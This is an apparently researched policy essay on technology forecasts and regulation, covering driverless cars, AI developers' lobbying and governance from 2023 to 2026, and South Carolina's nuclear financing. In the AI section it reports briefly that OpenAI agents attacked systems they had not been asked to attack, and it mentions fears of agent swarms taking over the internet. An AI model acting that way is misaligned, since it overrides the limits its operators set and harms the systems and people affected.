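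People have made a similar accusation about the hyperloop, a plan for passenger capsules in near-vacuum tubes that Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, published in 2013. The writer Paris Marx, in an interview with Streetsblog (2022) and elsewhere, said that Musk promoted it to stop California's high-speed railway. Ashlee Vance's biography of Musk partly supports this, reporting that he did not intend to build the hyperloop and hoped the railway would be cancelled. But Vance told Jalopnik (*Did Musk Propose Hyperloop to Stop California High-Speed Rail?*) that Marx's version was "vaguely accurate but a disingenuous take", and that Musk was reacting to a disappointing railway plan. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) presents the tactic as a success but gives no evidence that it worked. California kept building the railway, which ran late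 and over budget for other reasons.

### Driverless cars by 2020

Companies working on driverless cars gave dates that anyone could check.

| Who | Said in | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | 2012 | Ordinary people could use them within five years | A small trial in Phoenix in 2017, with safety drivers |
| Nissan | 2013 | Several affordable models by 2020 | None on sale |
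| Ford | 2016 | Robotaxis without steering wheels by 2021 | None in service |
| John Zimmer, Lyft | 2016 | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years | Very few |
| General Motors | 2017 | Robotaxis in big cities in 2019 | First paid driverless rides in 2022 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | First small service in 2025 |

States had begun to change their laws before most of these forecasts. Google lobbied Nevada, which in June 2011 became the first state to authorise driverless cars and told its motor vehicle department to write rules for them. California passed its own law in 2012. In August 2015, Arizona Governor Doug Ducey, who had signed the Theranos bill that spring, ordered state agencies to support testing. Arizona required no special permit. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company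 had not obtained a testing permit. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, and Ducey publicly welcomed them. His second order, in March 2018, set terms for cars with nobody at the wheel.

Congress came close to granting much more. Federal law let a manufacturer sell up to 2,500 vehicles a year that did not meet every safety standard, such as those written for cars with steering wheels. In September 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill to raise the limit in stages to 100,000. Supporters argued that driverless cars would prevent most of the crashes that human error causes. The bill would also have preempted state rules on the vehicles' design and performance, which might have cast doubt on California's permits. A Senate committee approved a similar bill, but several senators objected on safety grounds and it never reached a floor vote.

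### Two accidents and the rules that followed

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never recognised her as a pedestrian, partly because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety driver had been watching a video on a phone. The investigators mainly blamed the driver, but also Uber's poor safety practices and Arizona's weak oversight. Governor Doug Ducey suspended Uber's tests eight days after the death.

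One California agency required separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use. Another decided whether a company could charge fares. In August 2023 the second agency allowed Waymo, which had grown out of Google's project, and GM's subsidiary Cruise to charge for driverless rides at any hour in San Francisco. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

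The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars endangered the public and that the company had not disclosed the dragging. Cruise could still test with safety drivers. It later admitted giving federal investigators a false report, and GM stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. GM's shareholders bore most of that loss, but the injured woman had been exposed to a risk she had not agreed to take.

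Since 2021, a federal order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Because driverless cars have no driver to ticket, California passed a law in 2024 that lets police send the company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic rule. Police have been able to send these notices since July 2026.

### Waymo in 2026

Waymo began offering the public rides without safety drivers in the Phoenix suburbs in October 2020. By November 2026 it was operating in 15 metropolitan areas and providing half a million rides a week, or about 71,000 a day. That was far below the million a day that Waymo and Jaguar had envisaged in 2018 for a planned fleet of 20,000 cars.

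In its own published safety analysis of more than 100 million driverless miles, Waymo found far fewer injury crashes per million miles than it estimates for human drivers in the same areas. The human estimate comes from police records, which Waymo's researchers adjust for the streets its cars use and for unreported injuries.

Those adjustments involve judgement, but they would have to be badly wrong to eliminate so large a difference. Other limits matter more. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so the result does not show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive person in a new car. Deaths are too rare to compare confidently, at about 1.2 per 100 million miles nationally. Injury counts also leave out dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody.

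On 11 November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101. In a separate incident on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The DMV called the repeated entries "an imminent hazard to public safety". Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that the entries had continued despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps after similar incidents in May. After the ban, Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets. The ban lasts until the company shows that it has fixed the problem.

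### A late promise and a false one

Waymo's success shows that a technology can miss its promised date and still work. In 2020, driverless cars and hydrogen cars were both late, and both had received public favours. An official who discounted new promises because earlier ones had been missed would have been right about the dates in both cases, but could not have told from this which technology would eventually work. Current performance was more informative. Waymo was carrying members of the public with nobody at the wheel, while fuel-cell cars were losing customers to battery cars that cost less to run.

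The success is also narrower than forecast. Waymo sells rides in selected cities, whereas Nissan had promised cars that people could buy. Uber, Ford and GM stopped developing their own robotaxis, so most of the companies that made bold forecasts did not fulfil them.

California's driverless-car permits did not depend on anyone's forecast being right. The DMV could act within weeks of an incident, using evidence from the road. It could stop Cruise without stopping Waymo, and could later take Waymo off the freeways while leaving it on city streets. The permit system did not prevent the accidents, and Arizona's looser rules let Waymo start its public service sooner. Under the fuel-cell option, by contrast, carmakers received relief from the battery-car requirement in 2003, but the first large batch of hydrogen cars was not due until 2012.

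## What AI developers forecast and what governments granted, 2023–2026

California let driverless-car companies expand based on how their cars performed on the road, whereas AI developers have sought influence over policy much further ahead of their products. Since 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have told governments to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They have predicted both cures for major diseases and catastrophic attacks and accidents.

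The US government publicly endorsed these companies, let them help design the safety rules they would follow, and helped them resist state regulation. By December 2026 Congress had passed no binding safety law for the most advanced models. Forecasts had the most influence in 2023, when AI could do far less than its developers expected it to do later. Rivalry with China explains more of what the government did in 2025, and by mid-2026 officials were responding mainly to what AI models had already done.

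### The Senate hearings and the first commitments

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the company hoped its tools would one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that "our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things". Altman also feared that the industry could "cause significant harm to the world", and proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. In July Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the subcommittee that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks.

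In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied all six of the subcommittee's hearings on AI, at which 21 people testified, and found that senators often repeated the promised benefits without the qualifications. In July the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed cancer cures among AI's "enormously productive uses", two months after Altman had said that AI could not yet provide them. Optimism also came from outside the companies. At the same hearing Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, valued general intelligence at $14 quadrillion or more.

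Leach argues that the industry's representatives introduced such ideas and senators took them up, but the dates do not always support this. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, told the subcommittee in September that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, but Senator Cory Booker had used the same image in May. Senator Chris Coons was also worried about Chinese AI at the first hearing. Leach counts ten industry representatives among the witnesses, but the ten seem to include Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, academics with ties to industry who wanted stricter rules. The study is good evidence that senators and executives shared certain beliefs, but weaker evidence that senators got them from executives.

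On 21 July, four days before Amodei testified, seven companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made voluntary commitments at the White House. They agreed to test models for dangers before release, share information about risks and develop ways of marking AI-made content. Breaking these commitments carried no penalty. In October President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. The reporting threshold was higher than the computing power used to train any model then known, so officials had written the rule for models they expected rather than models in use.

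The clearest case of a government acting on AI forecasts came in 2023. ChatGPT's success had made the forecasts easier to believe, but no model had come close to curing cancer or helping someone build a biological weapon. Several senators also thought Congress had acted too late on social media and did not want to repeat the mistake. The companies gained a say in policy, although Congress did not create the licensing agency Altman had proposed. Blumenthal dismissed some experts' call for a pause in AI development because companies were in a "gold rush".

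### The extinction warning in Europe

In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning in a speech and praised the companies' voluntary commitments in the United States. Kayser-Bril argues that developers talked about distant dangers to draw attention away from present ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. In Kayser-Bril's account, the tactic worked, because von der Leyen pushed to weaken the act a few months later.

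The record fits this account only in part. In December 2023, three months after the speech, European negotiators agreed on binding duties for general-purpose AI models, with stricter ones for models that might pose a "systemic risk". The Commission's 2021 proposal had contained no such duties, and France and Germany had tried to replace them with codes of conduct, partly to protect young European developers. The Commission made its main proposal to loosen the act in November 2025, when its leaders were worried about European competitiveness. It sought to postpone the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. The extinction warning probably helped bring in rules that bound the people who had issued it, and hopes for European companies did more than the warning to weaken the act.

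Reactor makers won their liability limit by warning Congress how costly an accident could be. This undermines Kayser-Bril's further claim that the nuclear industry, unlike AI developers, always played down its dangers. But it supports the suspicion behind that claim, since it shows that companies can gain by telling a government how dangerous their product is.

### Stargate and the action plan

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025. The next day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and the heads of Oracle and SoftBank joined him at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years. The executives predicted more than 100,000 jobs and rapid progress against cancer and other diseases. The money was to come from investors, while Trump endorsed the project and offered to use emergency powers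 to speed up the supply of electricity.

The forecasts probably changed little about the project, because builders had started work on its first site, in Texas, in 2024. They were more useful to Trump, who could take credit on his second day in office for jobs and cures that were still years away. Beckert calls this kind of support promissory legitimacy.

Officials asked companies and the public what should go into a national AI plan. In March 2025 Anthropic told them to expect "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. The same month, Hassabis said AI matching humans at any task was five to ten years away. OpenAI based its submission more on competition with China than on forecast dates. It asked for relief from state AI laws and for freedom to train models on copyrighted work, and warned that Chinese developers would otherwise have the advantage.

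The plan appeared in July. According to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), it said the country was "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and made 103 recommendations, which were at varying stages of progress by August 2026. One recommendation was that agencies consider a state's AI rules when allocating federal AI funding, which was close to what OpenAI had wanted.

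The administration's response to Anthropic's request helps distinguish belief in the forecasts from rivalry with China. Anthropic wanted tighter limits on exports of AI chips to China, arguing that the decisive period was only a year or two away. The administration instead let Nvidia resume sales of a restricted chip to China in the same month as the plan, and in December it agreed to allow sales of a more powerful one. A government that accepted Anthropic's date would have had little reason to do this. Officials evidently believed that AI was important and that America had to lead, but they did not plan around a particular year. They also listened to Nvidia, which argued that Chinese developers should remain dependent on American chips.

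Foreign rivalry had led the US government to spend more on AI before. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, cites the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Reagan administration spent about $1 billion in the 1980s, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate AI. The initiative failed to meet its goals.

### From a ten-year bar on state laws to none

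In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that differing state rules would slow American companies and help China. That month Altman told senators that complying with 50 different sets of rules would be very difficult.

Amodei publicly opposed the bar, arguing that ten years was far too long when AI might change the world within two. The expectation of rapid progress could support either side, because faster progress might make conflicting state rules more damaging but would also make a decade without new state rules more dangerous. On 1 July the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. State officials of both parties had objected to losing their powers, and some senators worried about losing state laws that protected children and musicians.

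Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the effort, failed to revive it that year. On 11 December Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states with burdensome laws. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, describes the order as an attempt to bar states from regulating AI. The order could not bar them directly, because a president cannot override state law without Congress.

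The White House therefore asked Congress in its March 2026 framework to preempt state AI laws without creating a new federal regulator, according to AGORA's summary, *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a shorter preemption of three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). By December, none of the three main bills in Congress would have overridden stronger state laws.

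Forecasts of what AI would do had little influence on the December order, which was based on compliance costs and the race with China. They may have had more influence on the retreat from preemption, but by then supporters of state laws could point to actual incidents.

### The order that followed Mythos

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview proved so good at finding software flaws that officials began to treat advanced AI as a security problem. On 2 June Trump, who had abolished Biden's reporting rules 17 months earlier, signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Developers take part voluntarily (Newsday, 2026).

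The draft order of 22 May allowed the government up to 90 days for the review, and according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, some in the industry wanted 14. The signed order allowed 30. A consultant quoted by PPC Land (2026) said that Trump had delayed signing after objections from the industry, including from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI. Trump had also worried publicly that such a policy could make America lose its technological lead. A demonstrated ability seems to have led the government to consider a review, while lobbying and rivalry with China made it shorter.

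Eight days later, Amodei confirmed in the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* how little forecasts had achieved on their own. In 2023 and 2024, Amodei wrote, people who looked only at what AI could do at the time saw a fairly ordinary technology, and it was hard to persuade most policymakers to regulate it. Anthropic had therefore asked mainly for transparency rules. Now that the dangers were visible, Amodei wanted a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with mandatory outside tests and the power to block a model.

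Amodei's essay still included large forecasts, such as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" if the trends behind AI progress continued for only another year or two. Because he expected such progress, Amodei asked drug regulators to prepare for faster approvals, for example by deciding in advance when an AI simulation could replace an animal test. A similar hope lay behind Japan's early approval of cell therapies, but under Amodei's proposal, regulators would write the standards early and would not have to accept a simulation until it met them.

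Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using fear as marketing. In August, Sacks raised a different objection in an online argument with Amodei, reported by Fortune (2026). He said that "a DMV for AI" would leave models waiting for approval and handicap the United States against China. Amodei conceded in the exchange that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world".

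### The antitrust waiver and the lawsuit

That summer a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems they had not been asked to attack, in an incident that involved the AI company Hugging Face. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that a more capable swarm with similar faults could cause a catastrophe. Amodei feared that in six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about such failures, but now wanted companies to slow down.

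Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. AI companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Competitors who agree to improve their products more slowly may break antitrust law, so Amodei asked the US government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

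A waiver of this kind would be granted partly on the strength of a forecast. It is unusual because the companies wanted permission to slow their progress, whereas the genetic engineers and carmakers of earlier decades wanted freedom from restrictions. Altman welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver. Trump rejected the calls for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

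On 18 September four AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They said the companies had agreed to slow down when Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's proposals on the day the essay appeared, and that slowing down would make subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs also cited a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a worldwide effort to slow automated AI research.

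The plaintiffs object to companies agreeing among themselves to slow down. They do not object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. A 1961 Supreme Court ruling protects such lobbying from antitrust claims. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies controlled its safety. The plaintiffs still have to show that a public essay and some favourable replies amounted to an agreement.

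One reason to be wary of a waiver is that a limit on the speed of progress could protect whichever company was ahead when the limit began. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Amodei's concern may still be sincere, and Karpf thought the warning about a commercial race to the bottom was correct.

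### The White House accord

Despite rejecting calls for regulation, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Its commitments did not include an antitrust waiver. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was also considering whether to give the accord legal force.

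The accord contained no dates. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to the deadlines below. Stan (2026) collected them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own model-safety team | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
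| Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members review its compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Anyone will be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31, but the quality of the audit will be harder to judge because each company sets its own minimum standards and the auditor has no deadline for finishing. New Jersey's telephone regulators had a similar problem because they had a firm deadline for a broadband network but no clear test of what counted as one.

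The accord responded more to incidents than to forecasts. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the purpose of the controls as "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". OpenAI's agents had accessed systems in much this way in the summer. Rivalry with China and the president's dislike of regulation help to explain why the commitments remained voluntary.

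The companies also gained by helping to set the terms and dates of their own supervision. The task force consists of government officials, but one of its vice chairs, Scott Kupor, is a former managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI.

Two weeks before the accord, a coalition of civil-society groups had asked the Senate for stronger measures, including mandatory government standards and compulsory independent audits. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published their letter (ARI, 2026). The signatories acknowledged that voluntary transparency was progress, but said it reached "only as far as tech companies will allow". They based their case mainly on recent incidents and whistleblowers' accounts, but also warned of risks to humanity's survival.

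### Bills that would bind developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to disclose safety information, and Anthropic supported all three. Congress has been slower. In July 2026 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have required independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers. Obernolte said that regulation had to keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan later revised the bill without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor, and two more proposals followed.

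*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three bills on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
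| SAFE AI Act, draft | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability for unintended actions, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act relies the most on forecasts. Its limits on the growth of capabilities are meant to prevent AI from improving itself faster than people can supervise it. Developers say this process has begun, but nobody has seen it run its full course. The sponsors' timetable is less urgent than this fear. The government could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months, which would be July 2028 if Congress passed it in January 2027. Amodei forecast that a swarm capable of taking over the internet would arrive before then, between March and September 2027.

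### What lobbying can explain

Tanglis and O'Grady counted every federal lobbyist who reported working on AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles at least once in a year.

| Year | Lobbyists working on AI issues | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,311 | 11% |
| 2021 | 1,269 | 10% |
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% |

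They conclude that this surge "effectively throttled" federal regulation. Corporate clients did 82% of the hiring in 2025, so legislators heard much more from companies than from unions or consumer groups. But the figures count people rather than money or hours, so a lobbyist who mentioned AI once counts as much as one who worked only on AI. Many of the lobbyists worked for hospitals, banks and shops, which use AI but do not build advanced models. The number of lobbyists was also flat until 2023 and then rose along with public attention, so they cannot have caused that attention.

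The US Chamber of Commerce employed the most lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Google had 45 and Nvidia 28. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders made the best-known forecasts, are not among the 31 largest employers. Their influence in Washington probably depended more on their chief executives' direct access to officials.

Industry also spent on elections. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour stricter regulation.

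The industry did not get everything it lobbied for. The Senate rejected the ten-year bar almost unanimously in a year when more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists worked on AI. A year later, companies got the review period in Trump's June order cut by two thirds. Lobbyists may find it easier to change a detail in a draft than to win a recorded vote on an unpopular measure, though two cases are not enough to be sure. Lobbying may also have mattered most for bills that committees never took up, but such influence leaves few traces.

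### Does talk of general intelligence confer authority?

Some critics consider the promise of AGI, which lobbying figures don't measure, the main source of the developers' power. The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because people can use its expected benefits to justify almost any present sacrifice. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has argued for building more data centres despite their emissions, because he thinks people are not organised to solve climate change and AGI has a better chance. AI Now objects that promoters of earlier technologies at least had to explain how those technologies would solve a problem. It also complains that such talk leads people to treat AI engineers as experts on medicine or education, in place of nurses and parents.

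AI Now overstates how confident the industry has been. It writes that companies "constantly assert that AGI is months or weeks away", even though its own notes cite Hassabis's estimate of five to ten years. But its main complaint does not depend on the date, because a minister who expects AGI in ten years may still neglect slower remedies in the meantime.

In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) found the same four techniques for claiming authority in two essays from late 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Both writers deny being prophets but still make prophecies. They present AGI as the next stage of history, without discussing other paths. They acknowledge risks, but within a story that ends well. They also make their own companies seem indispensable without mentioning those companies' commercial interests. Because the two firms compete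 and have different cultures, Barkett attributes the similarity at least partly to the position they share.

Another explanation is that Altman and Amodei had seen similar evidence about AI progress and believed similar things. Barkett also acknowledges that a close reading of two essays cannot show whether they persuaded anyone. Leach's study of the hearings partly fills that gap, since it records senators talking in similar terms.

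Governments gave the forecasters only some of what they asked for. Congress did not create Altman's licensing agency in 2023. The administration did not tighten chip exports as Anthropic wanted in 2025, and in June 2026 it chose a voluntary review over the mandatory one Amodei was about to propose. The requests that succeeded, such as help with data centres and pressure on state laws, matched what the administration already wanted. Talk of AGI seems to have won the forecasters attention and access, but officials chose which parts of their advice to follow. The critics could answer that this selection is the problem, because forecasts gave officials respectable reasons for policies that favoured the industry.

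### Did developers ask to be constrained?

Developers reply that people who only wanted power would not have asked for regulation. Anthropic has the best claim to this defence. It supported the three state laws, opposed the ten-year bar and asked for the government to have the power to block Anthropic's own products. Amodei complained in September that this advocacy had brought accusations of hype and attempted regulatory capture. In late 2026 Altman and Brockman also called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". By then, many of the developers' forecasts about AI's abilities had come true, which gave legislators a reason to take the next ones seriously.

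OpenAI's record is less consistent. In May 2023 Altman proposed licences for advanced models. In 2024 the company opposed a California bill that would have required safety precautions for the most expensive models, and the governor vetoed it. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". He may have changed his mind as Chinese developers caught up, but his 2023 proposal had placed no burden on OpenAI, because Congress was not close to adopting it.

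Anthropic has faced a similar charge. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that the company had been showing to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than before. A company can be right about what AI will do without being impartial about the rules it should follow.

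Six weeks later Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out stricter principles for legislation, including evaluators inside companies and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next large model by at least six weeks. A delay is stronger evidence of commitment than an essay, because it gives competitors time to catch up. That evidence is weaker if the delay also wins the company influence over the eventual law. Anthropic was ahead of most of its competitors, so it had less to lose from a six-week delay than they did.

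## Electricity built on forecasts: reactors and data centres, 2007–2026

Data centres that run AI models can use as much power as a city, so forecasting AI's growth also means forecasting electricity demand. Utilities must build lines and power stations years before that demand arrives, and regulators decide who pays if it never does. South Carolina made a similar decision in 2007, when it let utilities charge customers for reactors still under construction. The utilities abandoned two of them in 2017 after spending $9 billion. In 2025 Ohio put more of the risk on the companies making the forecasts by requiring new data centres to pay for most of the capacity they request, even if they don't use it.

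### Paying for a reactor before it runs

State commissions set most private utilities' electricity prices to cover costs plus a return on investment, as New Jersey once did with telephone prices. In South Carolina, customers had traditionally paid for a power station only after it began running. Until then, shareholders and lenders carried the risk.

In the mid-2000s Westinghouse was promoting a new reactor, the AP1000, which builders would assemble from prefabricated parts. Nobody had tried this on a real site, and utilities wanted protection before they ordered one. According to the Post and Courier's *SC power companies set billions on fire to build a nuke plant* (2024), Belton Zeigler, a former general counsel of the utility SCANA, helped draft the bill that became the Base Load Review Act. Zeigler also hosted a meeting to hear manufacturers' views, and some attendees recalled that he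 dismissed most of their suggestions.

The legislature acted quickly. A Senate committee approved the bill by 21 votes to 1 on 3 April 2007. The House received it on 17 April and passed it 104–6 the next day without sending it to a committee. Governor Mark Sanford warned that it gave customers too little protection, according to the Spartanburg Herald-Journal, but let it become law without his signature.

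Under the South Carolina General Assembly's *Base Load Review Act* (2007), a utility first asked the state's Public Service Commission to approve a schedule and a cost estimate. If the commission agreed, the plant's costs counted as prudent and could not be challenged as long as construction kept to both. Each year the utility could then raise its prices to cover interest for lenders and a return for shareholders on what it had spent on a reactor so far. If it abandoned the reactor, it could still recover the money it had spent, provided it proved that stopping was prudent.

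If a utility had spent $1 billion and its financing cost 10% a year, customers would pay $100 million a year during construction and still owe the full $1 billion at the end. Supporters said this saved money because postponed interest itself accrues interest. At 10%, a debt of $1 billion grows to $2.1 billion in eight years if nobody pays anything. The saving was real, but it went to the people who were customers when the plant opened, and earlier customers paid for it.

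Chip Campsen, who cast the only vote against the bill in committee, told lobbyists that his own mortgage would also be cheaper if his neighbour paid to build his house. Campsen recalls in *How the S.C. Legislature Paved the Way for Nuclear Mess* that they assured him the reactors were practically "off-the-shelf". He suggested a performance bond, which would have paid out if the builder failed to finish, but they replied that Westinghouse's guarantee was enough. Campsen wrote this after the project failed, but his vote shows that he objected at the time.

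The approved estimate was also a weak limit. A utility could ask for a later date or a higher cost, and the commission had to agree if it found that imprudence had not caused the change. Shareholders earned a return on what the utility spent, so an approved overrun could increase their profit.

### The failure of V.C. Summer

SCANA's electricity subsidiary and Santee Cooper, a state-owned utility, decided to build two AP1000 reactors at the V.C. Summer nuclear station north of Columbia. They expected the first to start running in 2016 and the second in 2019. SCANA's customers paid for the work through nine price rises, which eventually made up 18% of their bills, or about $27 a month.

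People inside the project doubted it early on. Westinghouse noted "a general feeling that the AP1000 projects are at risk" in a confidential 2011 assessment, quoted in *A Nuclear Energy Meltdown Scrambles Southern Politics* by the Sierra Club, which opposed the reactors. In 2015 SCANA gave regulators a completion cost estimate roughly $500 million below its own finance team's. Carlette Walker, who had led that team, later testified that colleagues had written the testimony in her name while she was on leave, according to ENR's *South Carolina Reaches $2-Billion Settlement Over Unfinished Nuclear Plant*. The engineering firm Bechtel sent the utility a damning review in early 2016, but regulators did not see it for more than a year.

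Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in March 2017, which made its guarantee worth far less than the lobbyists had implied. The utilities abandoned the reactors four months later. Four executives then pleaded guilty to federal crimes.

| Executive | Position | Offence admitted | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin Marsh | Chief executive, SCANA | Conspiracy to commit fraud | 2 years in prison |
| Stephen Byrne | Executive vice president, SCANA | Conspiracy to commit fraud | 15 months in prison |
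| Jeffrey Benjamin | Senior vice president, Westinghouse | Causing SCANA to keep false records | A year and a day in prison |
| Carl Churchman | Project director, Westinghouse | Lying to federal investigators | 6 months of home detention |

According to the Justice Department's *Fourth and Final V.C. Summer Executive Sentenced for Misconduct*, SCANA executives learned in late 2016 of delays that put up to $2.2 billion in federal tax credits at risk, and withheld this from regulators to keep the project going. The commission had little independent means of checking a schedule, so the main safeguard was honest reporting by the utility, but the act rewarded the utility for continuing.

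In 2018 the legislature repealed the act and adopted a stricter definition of prudence. A committee's version of the South Carolina General Assembly's *Bill 4375* (2018) would have let the commission presume imprudence once a project's cost passed 120% of the first estimate, which would have held the utility to its original forecast instead of the latest revision.

After the repeal, customers still owed money for the reactors. That December the commission let the Virginia company Dominion Energy buy SCANA and collect another $2.3 billion from customers (Brown and Moore 2018). This was far less than SCANA had wanted, and a settlement valued the reduction at up to $2 billion. Cash refunds were much smaller. Dominion's came to $121 million for 1.1 million current and former customers, about $110 each on average, and some cheques were for a few cents. Santee Cooper's customers won a price freeze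 until the end of 2024 and $520 million, part of which went to lawyers.

The SC Daily Gazette's *Here's how much SC power customers are still paying* (2024) found that the average Dominion household was paying just over $8 a month for the abandoned reactors and had about 15 years left. Santee Cooper's customers will pay until at least 2032. The utility has refinanced some of its debt, including part of what it borrowed for the reactors, with repayment dates as late as 2056.

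### Vogtle, and a plan to finish Summer

Fraud does not explain all of this, since Georgia built two reactors of the same design with the same contractor and had much the same trouble without a comparable criminal case. Georgia Power and its partners expected the new units at the Vogtle plant to enter service in 2016 and 2017 and cost about $14 billion. The units entered service in 2023 and 2024 and cost $35 billion. Georgia also let its utility charge customers during construction, and the federal government guaranteed $12 billion of the owners' loans. The Post and Courier reported that Vogtle would add 10% to an average customer's monthly bill.

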